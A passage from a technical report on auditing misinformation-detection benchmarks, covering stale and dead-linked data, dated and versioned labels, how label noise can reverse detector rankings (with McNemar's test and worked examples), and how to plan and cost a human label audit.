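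Links in fact-checks fail too, often because a platform has removed the linked post. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of misinformation that uses images and other media, found that links failed fastest just after publication. Its authors expect the most harmful claims to disappear most often. Many fact-checkers, but not all, save copies in web archives.

A detector can learn to treat dead links as a sign of misinformation. Xiao and Mayer describe a classifier of news websites trained on data in which every "real news" site was active, but only 34% of the misinformation sites still were. The classifier may have learned to recognise abandoned websites.

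Lost data also makes old results hard to check. Xiao and Mayer looked for the data and code behind 50 papers, most of which had analysed tweets. On their own, they could find complete data or methods for only 14. The search was harder because Twitter had closed its research interface.

### Old topics

Researchers still use LIAR long after its topics have aged. In Xiao and Mayer's review, about half of the papers on checking claims used either LIAR or data taken directly from PolitiFact. The papers that cite LIAR appeared two years after it on average, but some appeared much later, and Verma was still using it as a test set in 2026.

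LIAR's labels may still be correct, since most political statements are about a particular time, but a good score on them is weak evidence that a detector can handle current claims. Xiao and Mayer expect classifiers that learned word frequencies from LIAR to fail on today's topics. They didn't test this on LIAR, but the lower scores under chronological splits are consistent with their prediction.

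### Dating the claim and the evidence

The easiest remedy is to attach a date to every claim and ask for the verdict as of that date. "Joe Biden was president on 1 June 2022" will stay true. CommunityFact supplies a timestamp with each claim for this purpose.

The laboratory claim concerns a single past event, but the best available verdict on it depends on when the evidence ends. The item therefore needs an evidence cutoff date as well as a claim date.

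LiveFact ties its evidence and labels to dates. Xu and colleagues collected 737 news events from November 2025 and built three sets of evidence for each. One set ends three days before the event's headline date, one on that date and one three days after it. Every claim has a final label that never changes and a separate label for each set, based on what the evidence could establish by then.

| Evidence up to | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
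|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| The headline date | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Three days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |

The final labels include 1,473 ambiguous claims, such as those about secret motives that nobody can confirm. Assuming these are ambiguous throughout, another 2,225 claims can't be settled three days before the event, 125 can't be settled on the day, and 16 still can't be settled three days after it.

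The choice of labels can reverse a ranking. These are scores with the earliest evidence:

| | Accuracy, final labels | Accuracy, labels that fit the evidence | Macro F1, labels that fit the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.9% | 68.4% | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% | 80.7% | 64.2 |
| Always "Ambiguous" | 33.5% | 84.2% | 30.5 |

GPT-5.1 leads by four points on the final labels, where models get credit for correct guesses about events that haven't happened yet. GPT-5.2 leads by twelve points on the labels that fit the evidence. On those labels, always answering "Ambiguous" is more accurate than any of the 18 models that Xu and colleagues compared, so macro F1 is a better measure than accuracy here.

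Xu and colleagues chose a three-day period because reporting usually peaks within two or three days of a headline, and longer periods added little in their pilot studies. This suits breaking news, but it can't test how detectors handle slower changes such as PolitiFact's reversal, which came eight months after the original verdict.

### Re-verifying and versioning labels

Builders who want a benchmark to reflect current knowledge have to recheck its labels periodically, but not all of them. Across the five benchmarks that Jiang and colleagues studied, only 7.5% of the questions were time-sensitive.

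Overwriting old labels would make earlier scores impossible to reproduce, so builders should keep each version with its date and reason. PolitiFact's withdrawn article is a good model, because the original text is still online below a dated explanation. In AVeriTeC's terms, the history of Yan's claim could look like this:

| From | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 16 September 2020 | Refuted | PolitiFact's original rating |
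| 17 May 2021 | Not Enough Evidence | PolitiFact withdrew the rating and called the claim disputed |

A researcher could then score a detector with 2020 evidence against the first label and one with current evidence against the second.

Labels from Community Notes need a different kind of check, because a note can lose its status even when the facts haven't changed. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed after raters found them helpful, and 13,202 (30.2%) later lost that status and disappeared. Once a note was visible, users whose views differed from its author's increasingly voted against it, and Chuai and colleagues conclude that this explains a substantial part of the losses. Many of the lost notes may therefore have been accurate.

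To let statuses settle, Singh and colleagues used notes written in 2025 and took each note's status from an archive that runs to 27 March 2026, which gave even the newest notes almost three months. That should be long enough if X applies the rule described in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), which locks a note's status after two weeks. But a benchmark that keeps only the notes still there after the wait will contain fewer of the most contested claims, because notes on health and politics disappear more often than others.

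### Replacing the items

Re-verification doesn't bring in new topics, so builders have to replace items to cover them. LiveFact and CommunityFact are both designed to make this routine. Xu and colleagues plan a new LiveFact release every month. CommunityFact has no fixed schedule, but anyone with a newer archive of Community Notes can choose a date range and rerun the same program.

That program keeps the latest helpful note on each post, drops notes about images and videos, and limits the data to politics and finance in the five most common languages. The 2025 release has 12,414 claims for training and 3,578 later ones for testing. Singh and colleagues split each combination of language and topic separately, so the cutoff date varies by group. The test set holds the newest 8% of the English political claims but the newest third of the English financial ones. If claims arrived evenly over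 the year, the political test claims cover about one month and the financial ones about four.

Building CommunityFact cost about 800 dollars for models and more than 500 euros for human validation. LiveFact's claims cost 56 dollars to generate, but people have to review every claim at least three times. Xu and colleagues say this limits how many they can release each month.

### What refreshing costs

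When a benchmark such as VeriTaS releases a new set of items, scores on it can't be compared directly with earlier scores. Suppose detector A scored 80 on the spring release and detector B scores 76 on the autumn release. If A scores 73 on the autumn release, B is ahead by three points on the same items. Benchmark builders should therefore keep a few older detectors available and test them on every release.

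Singh and colleagues describe their scores for detectors that search the web as estimates for one point in time, because search results change and providers alter their systems. They plan to release logs of the searches and sources, which will let others inspect the old results but not repeat them on new claims.

Automation also changes the claims themselves. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote all of LiveFact's claims, including the false ones. For an event about three Chinese astronauts stranded in orbit, it invented a leaked bulletin that said they had used over 65% of their emergency oxygen. One advantage of such a claim is that a detector can't look up an existing fact-check. But the detector also can't trace the claim to its source, as fact-checkers often do with real rumours, because nobody ever spread it. The detector could instead learn that a dramatic claim with no search results is fake, which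 would be a poor rule for real breaking news.

CommunityFact's false claims circulated in real posts before GPT-5.5 reworded them. Many of its true claims come from the notes instead. People who write corrections probably choose different facts and details than people who post rumours do, and a trained classifier could learn that difference. Singh and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to write true and false claims at the same length and level of detail, which removes only the most obvious clues. An auditor can look for the rest with the keyword test. To measure the effect of the rewording, the auditor could also run the same detectors on the original posts and the rewritten claims, using only posts that make a single claim so that the label stays the same.

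## How much remaining noise a comparison can tolerate

No audit removes every fault. Reviewers miss errors that all the flagging models share, and they rarely have time to read unflagged items. The wrong labels that remain after an audit's corrections are the residual noise. The harm they do to a comparison depends on their number, but even more on which items they affect.

The two detectors from the opening section can serve as a test case. On 1,000 claims labelled true or false, A matches 850 labels (85.0%) and B matches 820 (82.0%). Claim by claim, the results look like this:

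| | B matches the label | B contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| A matches the label | 760 | 90 |
| A contradicts the label | 60 | 90 |

Because only two verdicts are possible, A and B agree on the 760 claims where both match the label and on the 90 where both contradict it. They disagree on the other 150, called the discordant items. A matches the label on 90 of these and B on 60, so A's entire lead is the difference of 30.

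### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses the discordant items to judge whether chance could explain a lead. If A and B were equally good, each discordant item would be like the toss of a fair coin. The difference between the two counts would then have a standard deviation of √150, or about 12.2. The test expresses the actual difference in these units:

z = (90 − 60) / √(90 + 60) = 2.45

Chance alone would produce a z beyond 1.96 in either direction 5% of the time, and beyond 2.45 about 1.4% of the time, so A's lead is statistically significant. Treating the two accuracies as results from separate test sets would give a z of only 1.81, because that calculation ignores that A and B mostly classify the same claims correctly.

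A significant result means that A would probably also match more labels on another sample from the same source, but it doesn't show that the labels are right.

### Relabelling only the discordant items

When a reviewer corrects the label of a claim on which A and B agree, both detectors gain a point or both lose one, and the difference between them stays the same. When A and B disagree, the correction takes a point from one and gives it to the other, so the difference changes by two. Let w_A be the number of wrong labels among the 90 claims credited to A, and w_B the number among the 60 credited to B. Then

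corrected lead = 30 − 2(w_A − w_B)

The other 850 claims don't appear in this formula, so relabelling the 150 discordant claims shows which detector is more accurate just as well as relabelling all 1,000 would. At the ClearFacts reviewers' rate of four minutes per claim, two people would spend a combined 20 hours instead of 133. Suppose they find 12 wrong labels among A's 90 claims and 5 among B's 60. A's lead falls from 30 claims to 16 and z falls to 1.31, so the difference is no longer significant.

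This shortcut gives the difference between the accuracies but not the accuracies themselves, because many of the 90 unchecked claims that both detectors got "wrong" may well be mislabeled. A researcher who relabels only the discordant items should report the corrected difference and leave the two original scores unchanged. The shortcut also works for accuracy with more than two labels, although both detectors can then be wrong on a discordant item.

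It does not work for macro F1. The F1 score for the class "true" can be written as

F1 = 2 × (true claims the detector found) / (claims it called true + claims labelled true)

Correcting a label on which A and B agree changes the numerator and the number of claims labelled true by the same amounts for both detectors. But if one of them calls many more claims true than the other, the same changes affect the two fractions differently. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 claims are labelled true, that A calls 150 claims true (100 of them correctly), and that B calls 280 true (150 correctly). These numbers fit the table above. There are 40 claims that both detectors call true and the benchmark labels false. If reviewers find that all 40 are in fact true, the scores change as follows:

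| | A correct | B correct | A macro F1 | B macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 850 | 820 | 0.740 | 0.753 |
| 40 labels corrected | 890 | 860 | 0.825 | 0.818 |

A still leads by 30 claims in accuracy, but the order by macro F1 has reversed, even though no labels were corrected on claims where the detectors disagree. An auditor who compares detectors by macro F1 therefore also has to check the labels of claims where they agree.

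*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) presents ATLAS, a more general method for focusing reviewers' time on the labels that affect the result. ATLAS predicts which labels experts would correct and uses those predictions to choose which ones they check when estimating a particular score. It also maintains an interval for the corrected score that remains valid whenever the auditor stops. In the paper's experiments, ATLAS typically reached the desired precision with far fewer checks than other methods with the same guarantee.

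### Random flips

If nobody can relabel the discordant items, a researcher has to make assumptions about the label errors. The mildest is that every label has the same chance e of being wrong, regardless of the claim or the detectors' outputs. A detector with true accuracy a then matches a label when both are right or both are wrong.

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

Subtracting one detector's score from the other's cancels the constant term e. The gap is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so it shrinks but keeps its sign as long as e is below one half. If detectors A and B have accuracies of 85.0% and 82.0% on correct labels, flipping 10% of the labels (e = 0.1) lowers them to 78.0% and 75.6% on average, and A's lead falls from 3.0 points to 2.4.

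A and B still disagree on the same 150 claims, so z shrinks by the same factor, from 2.45 to 1.96. Because z grows with the square root of the number of claims, returning it to 2.45 requires 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many claims.

| Flip rate e | A's lead in points | z | Claims needed to restore z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 2.45 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 2.7 | 2.20 | 1,235 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 1.96 | 1,563 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 1.47 | 2,778 |
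| 30% | 1.2 | 0.98 | 6,250 |

Random label flips make a real difference between detectors A and B harder to detect with McNemar's test. A significant result is still good evidence of a real difference, because if A and B are equally good, the flips are as likely to help one as the other.

*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves a version of this result for any number of classes. If a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes, label noise preserves the order of any two classifiers as long as the flip rate is below (c − 1)/c, where c is the number of classes. That limit is 50% for two classes and 75% for AVeriTeC's four. The paper also proves that no other pattern of wrong labels preserves the order for every dataset and every pair of classifiers.

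The assumption is reasonable for data-entry mistakes or crowd workers who click at random, but not for most of the errors described in earlier sections. Labels copied from an event or a publisher are wrong for particular kinds of items, and detectors can differ in how they classify those items.

### Shared and independent errors

The lead of 2.4 points is an average, and the actual lead depends on which labels happen to flip. Each flip on a discordant item changes the lead by two claims, and flips elsewhere don't change it. At e = 10%, the lead therefore has a standard deviation of

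2 × √(150 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 7.3 claims

around its average of 24. Flips would wipe out A's lead only about once in a thousand times.

A and B are scored against the same wrong labels, so most of the effect of those labels cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Treating the two scores' errors as independent therefore overestimates the uncertainty in the difference. Flips give each detector's score a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 9.5 claims, and under independence the difference would have a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 13.4. With two classes, n items and d discordant ones, this overstates the standard deviation by a factor of √(n/2d), which is 1.8 here. The factor is larger for detectors that rarely disagree.

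Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025), in *BigO(Bench)*, found about the same in a simulation. Their benchmark tests whether language models can tell how a program's running time or memory use grows with input size. Its labels come from an automatic measurement that agrees with human annotation in 84% of cases for time and 82% for memory. To see whether errors at this rate could upset the ranking, they changed 15% of the labels and repeated this 400 times. On the time task, the difference between two models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.57 points when the same labels were changed for every model, and 1.52 points when the changes were made separately for each model. Across both tasks and three kinds of change, assuming that label errors affect each model independently overstated the uncertainty by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0.

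Random changes hardly affected the ranking. On the time task, all ten models lost between 13.7% and 14.3% of their scores, and on average none of the 45 pairs changed order. Chambon and colleagues also found that label noise caused less variation than the limited number of test problems (1.10 points against 1.89 on the time task).

The lead needed to rank one system above another depends on how a leaderboard treats errors that the systems share. *SALUS* (2026) audits BIRD, a benchmark for programs that turn questions into database queries, and estimates that 37% of the labels in its development set are wrong. It calculates that one system must lead another by about 5.09 points for 95% confidence that it is better. It also acknowledges that its noise model may overestimate the uncertainty, which would happen if the model gave each system a separate set of errors.

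Wrong labels can still distort a comparison when every detector is scored against them, because a particular wrong label may raise one detector's score and lower another's.

### Errors that affect one class more than the other

Suppose half the claims are true and half are false. A is right on 80% of the true claims and 88% of the false ones, while B is right on 72% and 92%. A leads by 8 points on true claims and trails by 4 on false ones, so overall it is ahead by 2 points, with 84% against 82%. Now 30% of the true claims get the label "false", and all the false claims keep their correct labels. The flips shrink A's lead on true claims by the factor 1 − 2 × 0.3, and its deficit on false claims stays as it is:

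(8 × 0.4 − 4) / 2 = −0.4

B is now ahead by 0.4 points because it answers "false" more often than A does, and those answers count as correct when a true claim is wrongly labeled "false". The order reverses once more than 25% of the true claims have the wrong label.

*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) describes such noise with a table of probabilities, one for each combination of true class and recorded label. The overall noise rate is the share of items with a wrong label, which here is 1 − (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1), or 15%. If the same 15% were spread evenly over both classes, A would still lead by 1.4 points.

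Several labelling methods produce this pattern. Labelling every article from an unreliable site "fake" mislabels accurate articles but rarely mislabels false ones. Copying a false rumour's verdict to posts that correct it also mislabels accurate posts.

Two detectors with nearly equal scores can have opposite strengths. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, compared models that judge whether a document supports a statement. On the ExpertQA dataset, GPT-4-turbo and the much smaller Bespoke-7B had the same balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. GPT-4-turbo was right on 68% of the supported statements and 53% of the unsupported ones, and Bespoke-7B had nearly the reverse. If the two results were exact opposites, mislabelling 10% of the supported statements as unsupported would put Bespoke-7B ahead by 1.5 points in plain accuracy on a test set whose classes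 were equal in size before the mislabelling.

Balanced accuracy offers some protection against label noise. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) cites a proof that, of all measures built from the two classes' error rates, only balanced accuracy keeps the same best classifier whatever the noise rates are. In the example, 350 claims are still labelled "true" and 650 are labelled "false". On these labels, A's balanced accuracy is 76.2% and B's is 74.6%, so A keeps its lead even though plain accuracy now favours B. This protection requires the errors to be random within each class. It fails if the mislabelled true claims are of a kind that B tends to call false.

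POPE, a benchmark for image models, shows how far class-dependent errors can upset a ranking. Its questions are about whether a photograph contains a certain object, such as a chair. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel the questions. Among those originally labelled "yes", 9.3% of the labels were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% among those labelled "no". Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and ranked 17 models again by F1 score for "yes".

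| | Original share of "yes" answers | Original accuracy | Corrected accuracy | F1 rank before | F1 rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 89.5% | 91.6% | 1 | 10 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 89.4% | 94.9% | 12 | 2 |

Too many of the original labels were "yes", which favoured the model that also answered "yes" too often. Balanced accuracy would not have revealed this. The original labels were evenly divided, so it equals plain accuracy there and puts the 26B model 0.1 points ahead, whereas the 78B model leads by 2.2 points on the corrected labels. The errors were probably not random within each class. Many of the wrong "yes" labels came from photographs of similar objects, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, and a model that tends to answer "yes" is likely to make the same mistake. Removing the ambiguous questions may also have contributed to the change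 in ranking.

In one case simulated in BigO(Bench), Chambon and colleagues moved labels on the memory task one step towards lower memory use, and 9 of 66 pairs of models changed order. Llama 4 Scout gained 5%, while the other eleven models lost between 0.4% and 6.7%. Almost 60% of Scout's wrong answers had been exactly one step too low, so many of them now counted as correct.

### Errors in the worst places

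If we assume nothing about the errors, we can give only a weak guarantee. If 15 of the 90 claims credited to A have wrong labels and all the other labels are right, A and B are each right on 75 discordant items and the lead disappears. One more such error puts B ahead. Each wrong label can change the lead by at most two claims, so the order is certain only if the noise rate is below half the observed gap, or below 1.5% for a gap of 3 points.

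Benchmarks rarely meet this condition. Judges disagreed with 9.7% of CommunityFact's labels, and at that error rate a lead would have to exceed 19.4 points to be certain. A test set of 1,000 would have 97 wrong labels. If they were random, only about 15 would be on discordant items. About nine of those would wrongly credit B and five or six would wrongly credit A, so correcting them would increase A's lead. The order would reverse only if the labels wrongly crediting A outnumbered those wrongly crediting B by at least 16.

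The errors have to be concentrated on claims that A gets credit for, which can happen if A was trained on labels with the same mistakes. For example, Twitter15 has the wrong label for the authentic photograph of the MH17 crash. A classifier trained on Twitter15 will probably predict that label and be marked right, while a language model that recognises the photograph as authentic will be marked wrong.

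Northcutt and colleagues saw this effect among 34 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They scored the classifiers separately on the test images whose wrong labels human reviewers had corrected. On the original labels, NASNet, a large network, came first and ResNet-18, a small one, came last. On the corrected labels, NASNet fell to 29th and ResNet-18 rose to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn the systematic mistakes in the labels more thoroughly. They also mention that developers may have chosen newer designs for their scores on the faulty labels.

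These images made up only 2.9% of the test set, and correcting them left the full ranking largely unchanged. To see what would happen with more noise, Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled images at random, so that the corrected ones made up a larger share. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when that share reached 9%. The crossing point depends on how the two networks compare on each group of images. If ResNet-50 leads by g points on the correctly labelled images and trails by h points on the others, they tie when the share of the others is

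g / (g + h)

If 9% of the images are mislabelled, h must be about ten times g for the two networks to tie. A network can therefore do much worse on the mislabelled images and still score higher overall, as long as those images are rare.

Northcutt and colleagues describe the necessary rise in noise as small. It is six percentage points, which would triple their starting estimate of 2.9%. That estimate is probably too low, though. When experts examined a sample of images that the algorithm hadn't flagged, they found a clearly better label for 3.2% of them. Together with their results for flagged images, this suggests that about 5% of the test set had a correctable error.

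Chambon and colleagues argue that this mechanism can't affect their own ranking, because none of their models ever trained on the benchmark's labels. The same argument applies to a comparison of two language models that receive only the claim, unless a fact-checker's mistake is in the pre-training text of only one model. That model may then repeat the mistake and get credit for it.

### Unverifiable items

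An unverifiable item has no correct label for a reviewer to restore, so counting wrong labels misses its effect. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 claims are unverifiable, which is as many as the 75% feasibility threshold allows. B has no way to judge them and matches half of the labels by guessing. A is a trained classifier that has learned a shortcut, and it matches 62%. Its advantage on the whole test is

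0.25 × (62 − 50) = 3.0 points

Detectors A and B each match 695 of the labels on the 750 claims that someone could check. On the other 250 claims, A matches 155 labels and B matches 125, so A's entire lead comes from claims that no one could check.

An advantage of 12 points on such claims is realistic. RoBERTa-large's macro F1 was 13 points higher than GPT-4's on the LIAR-New claims that were impossible to check. If B declines to answer and the benchmark counts this as an error, A's gain from the unverifiable claims rises to 15.5 points.

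McNemar's test does not detect this, because the shortcut would work equally well on another sample from the same benchmark. Reviewers who read the discordant items would notice it if they can mark a claim as unverifiable instead of having to choose a label. The researcher can then compare A and B on the remaining discordant items.

### Rankings before and after correction

The ClearFacts audit, which corrected 117 labels and removed 159 ambiguous items, changed the order of some leading detectors. Seo and colleagues ranked nine detectors before and after the audit. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact verification, fell from second to fifth. The table below lists the top five on the original labels and how often each answered "attributable" (the document supports the statement) on the ambiguous items. The last column is calculated from the shares that Seo and colleagues report for each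 type of ambiguity.

| | Macro F1, original | Macro F1, corrected | "Attributable" on ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 56% |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 | 81.2 | 56% |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 86% |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 84% |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 82% |

All five scores rose, but they rose least for MiniCheck and Claude, the two detectors that answered "attributable" least often, apparently because the label errors affected one class more than the other. Most of the corrections changed "not attributable" to "attributable". Most of the ambiguous items must have been labelled "not attributable" too, since o1 called 86% of them attributable and scored only 9.4 on them. The original labels therefore favoured stricter detectors, and correcting them removed that advantage. Claude's lead was large enough for it to stay first.

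Correcting the wrong labels probably explains more of MiniCheck's fall than removing the ambiguous items does. Between the two rankings, o1 went from 0.7 points behind MiniCheck to 4.2 ahead, a change of 4.9 points. MiniCheck scored 30.9 on the ambiguous items, 21.5 points more than o1. These items made up 9.1% of the collection, so if macro F1 behaved like accuracy, removing them would account for about 2 of the 4.9 points.

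Some of MiniCheck's fall may also be an artefact of the audit. The reviewers read only items selected using four other models, so MiniCheck still loses a point wherever it was the only model to contradict a wrong label. Relabelling every item on which MiniCheck and o1 disagree would show which is more accurate.

ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that the model CLIP could not classify in any of 324 crops, had a much higher error rate but a more stable ranking. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, checked the half that comes from ImageNet against an independent relabelling and found that 32% of those images had no correct label. Guo then compared the rankings of 103 classifiers before and after correction using Kendall's τ. This is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse, so it is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On a sample of the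 whole benchmark, τ was 0.90. On the ImageNet half, where a prediction counted as correct only if people had found that class in the image, τ was 0.93 and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places.

The values for ClearFacts and POPE below are calculated from the published rankings.

| Benchmark | Detectors ranked | Pairs that changed order | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Hard (sample) | 103 | about 5% | 0.90 |
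| ClearFacts | 9 | 3 of 36 (8%) | 0.83 |
| POPE | 17 | 66 of 136 (49%) | 0.03 |

The POPE ranking after correction is almost unrelated to the one before, although POPE's labels had far fewer errors than those of ImageNet-Hard. One reason is that all 17 models had original F1 scores between 85.7 and 90.1, so even a small advantage from the labels could move a model several places. Guo's classifiers range from networks trained only on ImageNet to models pre-trained on billions of images, so most pairs were probably far enough apart to keep their order. Scores on ClearFacts ranged from 59.0 to 76.0, and the only change in order was that MiniCheck fell below three models it had led by up to 3.7 points.

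The label errors also differed in direction. On POPE, they favoured models that often answer "yes", and the models varied a lot in how often they did. In ImageNet-Hard, wrong labels mostly seem to have added about as much credit as they removed. Under the strict scoring, 26% of the best model's original errors were marked correct and 13% of its original successes were marked wrong, so its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%.

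A high τ can also hide a change that affects which detector a researcher would choose. ClearFacts has a τ of 0.83, yet the best detector after Claude is MiniCheck by the original scores and o1 by the corrected ones. τ averages over all pairs of detectors, so it gives pairs whose order was never in doubt as much weight as close ones.

Label errors pose more risk when comparing a trained classifier with a language model on misinformation than when comparing two similar image networks. The classifier may have learned the mistakes in the labels, and the two detectors may lean towards different verdicts. They may also disagree often, which gives more examples where a wrong label can affect the result. Godbole and Jia found frequent disagreement even between two models with similar scores on the same task. GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-7B had average balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%, but in 5 of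 the 14 datasets they agreed on fewer than half of the statements that at least one of them called unsupported.

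## Planning, running and reporting an audit

An evaluator should make most of an audit's decisions before seeing any scores. These include which detectors to compare, how large a difference would matter, how many wrong labels it would take to erase that difference, and how to handle faulty items. The evaluator then runs the automatic checks, has people review a random sample, settles their disagreements, corrects or removes faulty items, and scores every detector again.

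### The gap that matters and the noise it can bear

Detectors A and B from the previous section disagree on 150 of 1,000 claims, and their scores differ by 30 claims. Suppose a platform already uses B and would switch to A only for an improvement of at least two points, or 20 claims. If the detectors disagree on 15% of claims, an observed gap of two points is statistically significant only if the test set has at least about 1,440 claims. The test set needs about 2,900 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point gap.

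A's observed lead of 30 is significant, but a few label errors could change that. Each wrong label on a discordant claim shifts the lead by two. If errors in A's favour outnumber those in B's by three, the true lead is 24, which is at the edge of significance. If they outnumber them by five, it is only 20.

To confirm from a random sample that the whole test set has no more than five labelling errors, reviewers would have to read about 390 claims without finding a wrong label, which is unlikely in any benchmark described so far. They can answer the question directly by relabelling the 150 discordant claims. They still need the random sample to estimate the benchmark's overall error rate.

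A detector's verdicts can also vary from run to run. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) compared ways of searching for evidence on 293 claims from AVeriTeC and two versions of FEVER. When they ran one of their detectors a second time, its language model received identical requests for all 293 claims but gave a different verdict on 20. The number of correct verdicts changed by only one on each dataset because the changes nearly cancelled out. They decided that a difference of up to four points was not enough evidence on its own that one method was better. An evaluator should therefore run each detector at least twice before relying on a two-point gap.

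### Automatic checks first

Searches for duplicates, keyword and date tests, and scans for fact-checking sites in the evidence take computer time but very little reading. If a benchmark fails these checks, the evaluator can choose another split or benchmark before paying reviewers. *IndustryBench-MIPU* (2026), a benchmark for reading product details from images, gives the same reason for putting automated checks before human review. It used a language model to screen 240,054 candidate annotations and dropped the 57,478 it flagged.

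A person should read flagged items before anyone deletes them. For *MisleadQA* (2026), which tests how language models cope with misleading context, two models that weren't part of the comparison flagged 266 items. A human reviewer inspected each one, excluded 64 and recorded the reason for every decision. Automatic deletion would also have removed the other 202, which the reviewer considered sound.

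### How many items to read

If reviewers find 10 wrong labels in a random sample of 100 items, the best estimate of the error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.9% to 17.6%. If the true rate were at the upper end of that interval, a sample of 100 would contain 10 or fewer wrong labels only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the lower end, the sample would contain 10 or more only 2.5% of the time.

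The hours in the table assume two reviewers who each spend four minutes on an item, as in the ClearFacts audit.

| Items read | Wrong labels found | 95% interval | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 3.3–21.8% | 7 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.9–17.6% | 13 |
| 200 | 20 | 6.2–15.0% | 27 |
| 400 | 40 | 7.2–13.4% | 53 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many items. Singh and colleagues found 9.7% disagreement among 361 CommunityFact items. If those items were a random sample, this method gives an interval of about 7% to 13%.

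A random sample with no label errors puts only a probable upper limit on the benchmark's error rate. If the true error rate is e, the chance that n random items are all correctly labelled is (1 − e)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when e is about 3/n, so a sample of 100 with no errors shows that the rate is probably below 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes an error-free sample of about 300.

An interval also applies only to the items from which the sample was drawn. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which tests what language models remember, reviewed 237 facts on which all four of its models had failed at least one question, and removed 43. It then examined 50 facts on which three of the four models had been wrong, found 3 errors, and concluded that poor questions were uncommon in the rest of the data. But 3 errors in 50 gives an interval of about 1% to 17%, and only for facts that three models got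 wrong. Facts on which most models were marked correct could also contain errors.

### Settling disagreements

Two reviewers should judge each item independently and record their reasons and sources. Besides "right" and "wrong", they need options for items that are ambiguous, unverifiable or stale. If they disagree, they can compare notes to catch oversights, and a third reviewer can decide the remaining cases. If both readings are still defensible, the third reviewer should mark the item as ambiguous instead of choosing between them.

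Discussion can resolve many disagreements. The two experts in the audit by Nahum and colleagues agreed on 75.7% of 222 examples at first and on 93.2% after discussing the rest. An audit should report both figures, because the second doesn't measure independent agreement. One reviewer may have persuaded the other.

Very low initial agreement suggests that the instructions or categories are unclear. For *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three annotators with experience in language processing checked 385 machine-written false texts, judging whether each kept the intended falsehood and whether it used the intended strategy. Their average kappa was 0.25 on one question and 0.27 on the other. A majority vote would still have produced a label for every text, but another three annotators might well have produced different labels. A pilot can reveal such problems early.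 *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with lists as answers, used two pilot rounds and excluded the pilot items from the final data.

A single reviewer can't reveal disagreement. In *When Verification Fails* (2026), one author validated all the generated false claims and accepted 84% to 87% of them, depending on the dataset. Most of the rejected claims were ambiguous rather than wrong. Some of the accepted claims may also have been ambiguous in ways a second reader would have noticed. The paper acknowledges that several annotators would have made the labels stronger.

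### Correcting items and scoring again

Corrections also need checking, because reviewers can replace one wrong label with another. In *ListQA*, at least one other reviewer verified each correction. Ambiguous or unverifiable items should stay in the released file, marked as such, so that others can calculate scores with and without them.

The evaluator then scores every detector, including older baselines, on the corrected labels and publishes both sets of scores with the number of items used for each. Seo and colleagues did this for the nine detectors in their ranking.

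For detectors A and B, the whole audit might take about 51 hours:

| Step | Claims | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot on training claims | 20 | 3 |
| Random sample of the test set | 200 | 27 |
| Discordant claims not already in the sample | about 120 | 16 |
| Third reviewer, if the first two disagree on a quarter | about 80 | 5 |
| Automatic checks and new scores | – | almost none |

Two reviewers would need a combined 133 hours to read all 1,000 claims, not counting third opinions. These estimates are probably low for claims that require research. The ClearFacts reviewers had the relevant document and a model's argument in front of them, but someone who has to search the web for evidence could easily need much longer than four minutes per claim.

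### Inspecting 25 correct and 25 incorrect predictions

Researchers who can't do a full audit can still read some of their detector's output. Thibault and colleagues recommend inspecting at least 25 random predictions that matched the label and 25 that didn't, each with its input, output and label. At four minutes each, 50 predictions take one person a little over three hours.

Inspecting 50 random items is very good at revealing common faults. If a quarter of a benchmark's claims are unverifiable, the chance that the sample includes none of them is less than one in a million. This supports Thibault and colleagues' view that such an inspection would have exposed the feasibility problem in most of the datasets they examined. Inspection is less reliable for rarer faults. The sample would include at least one wrong label with probability 0.92 if the error rate is 5%, but only 0.39 if it is 1%.

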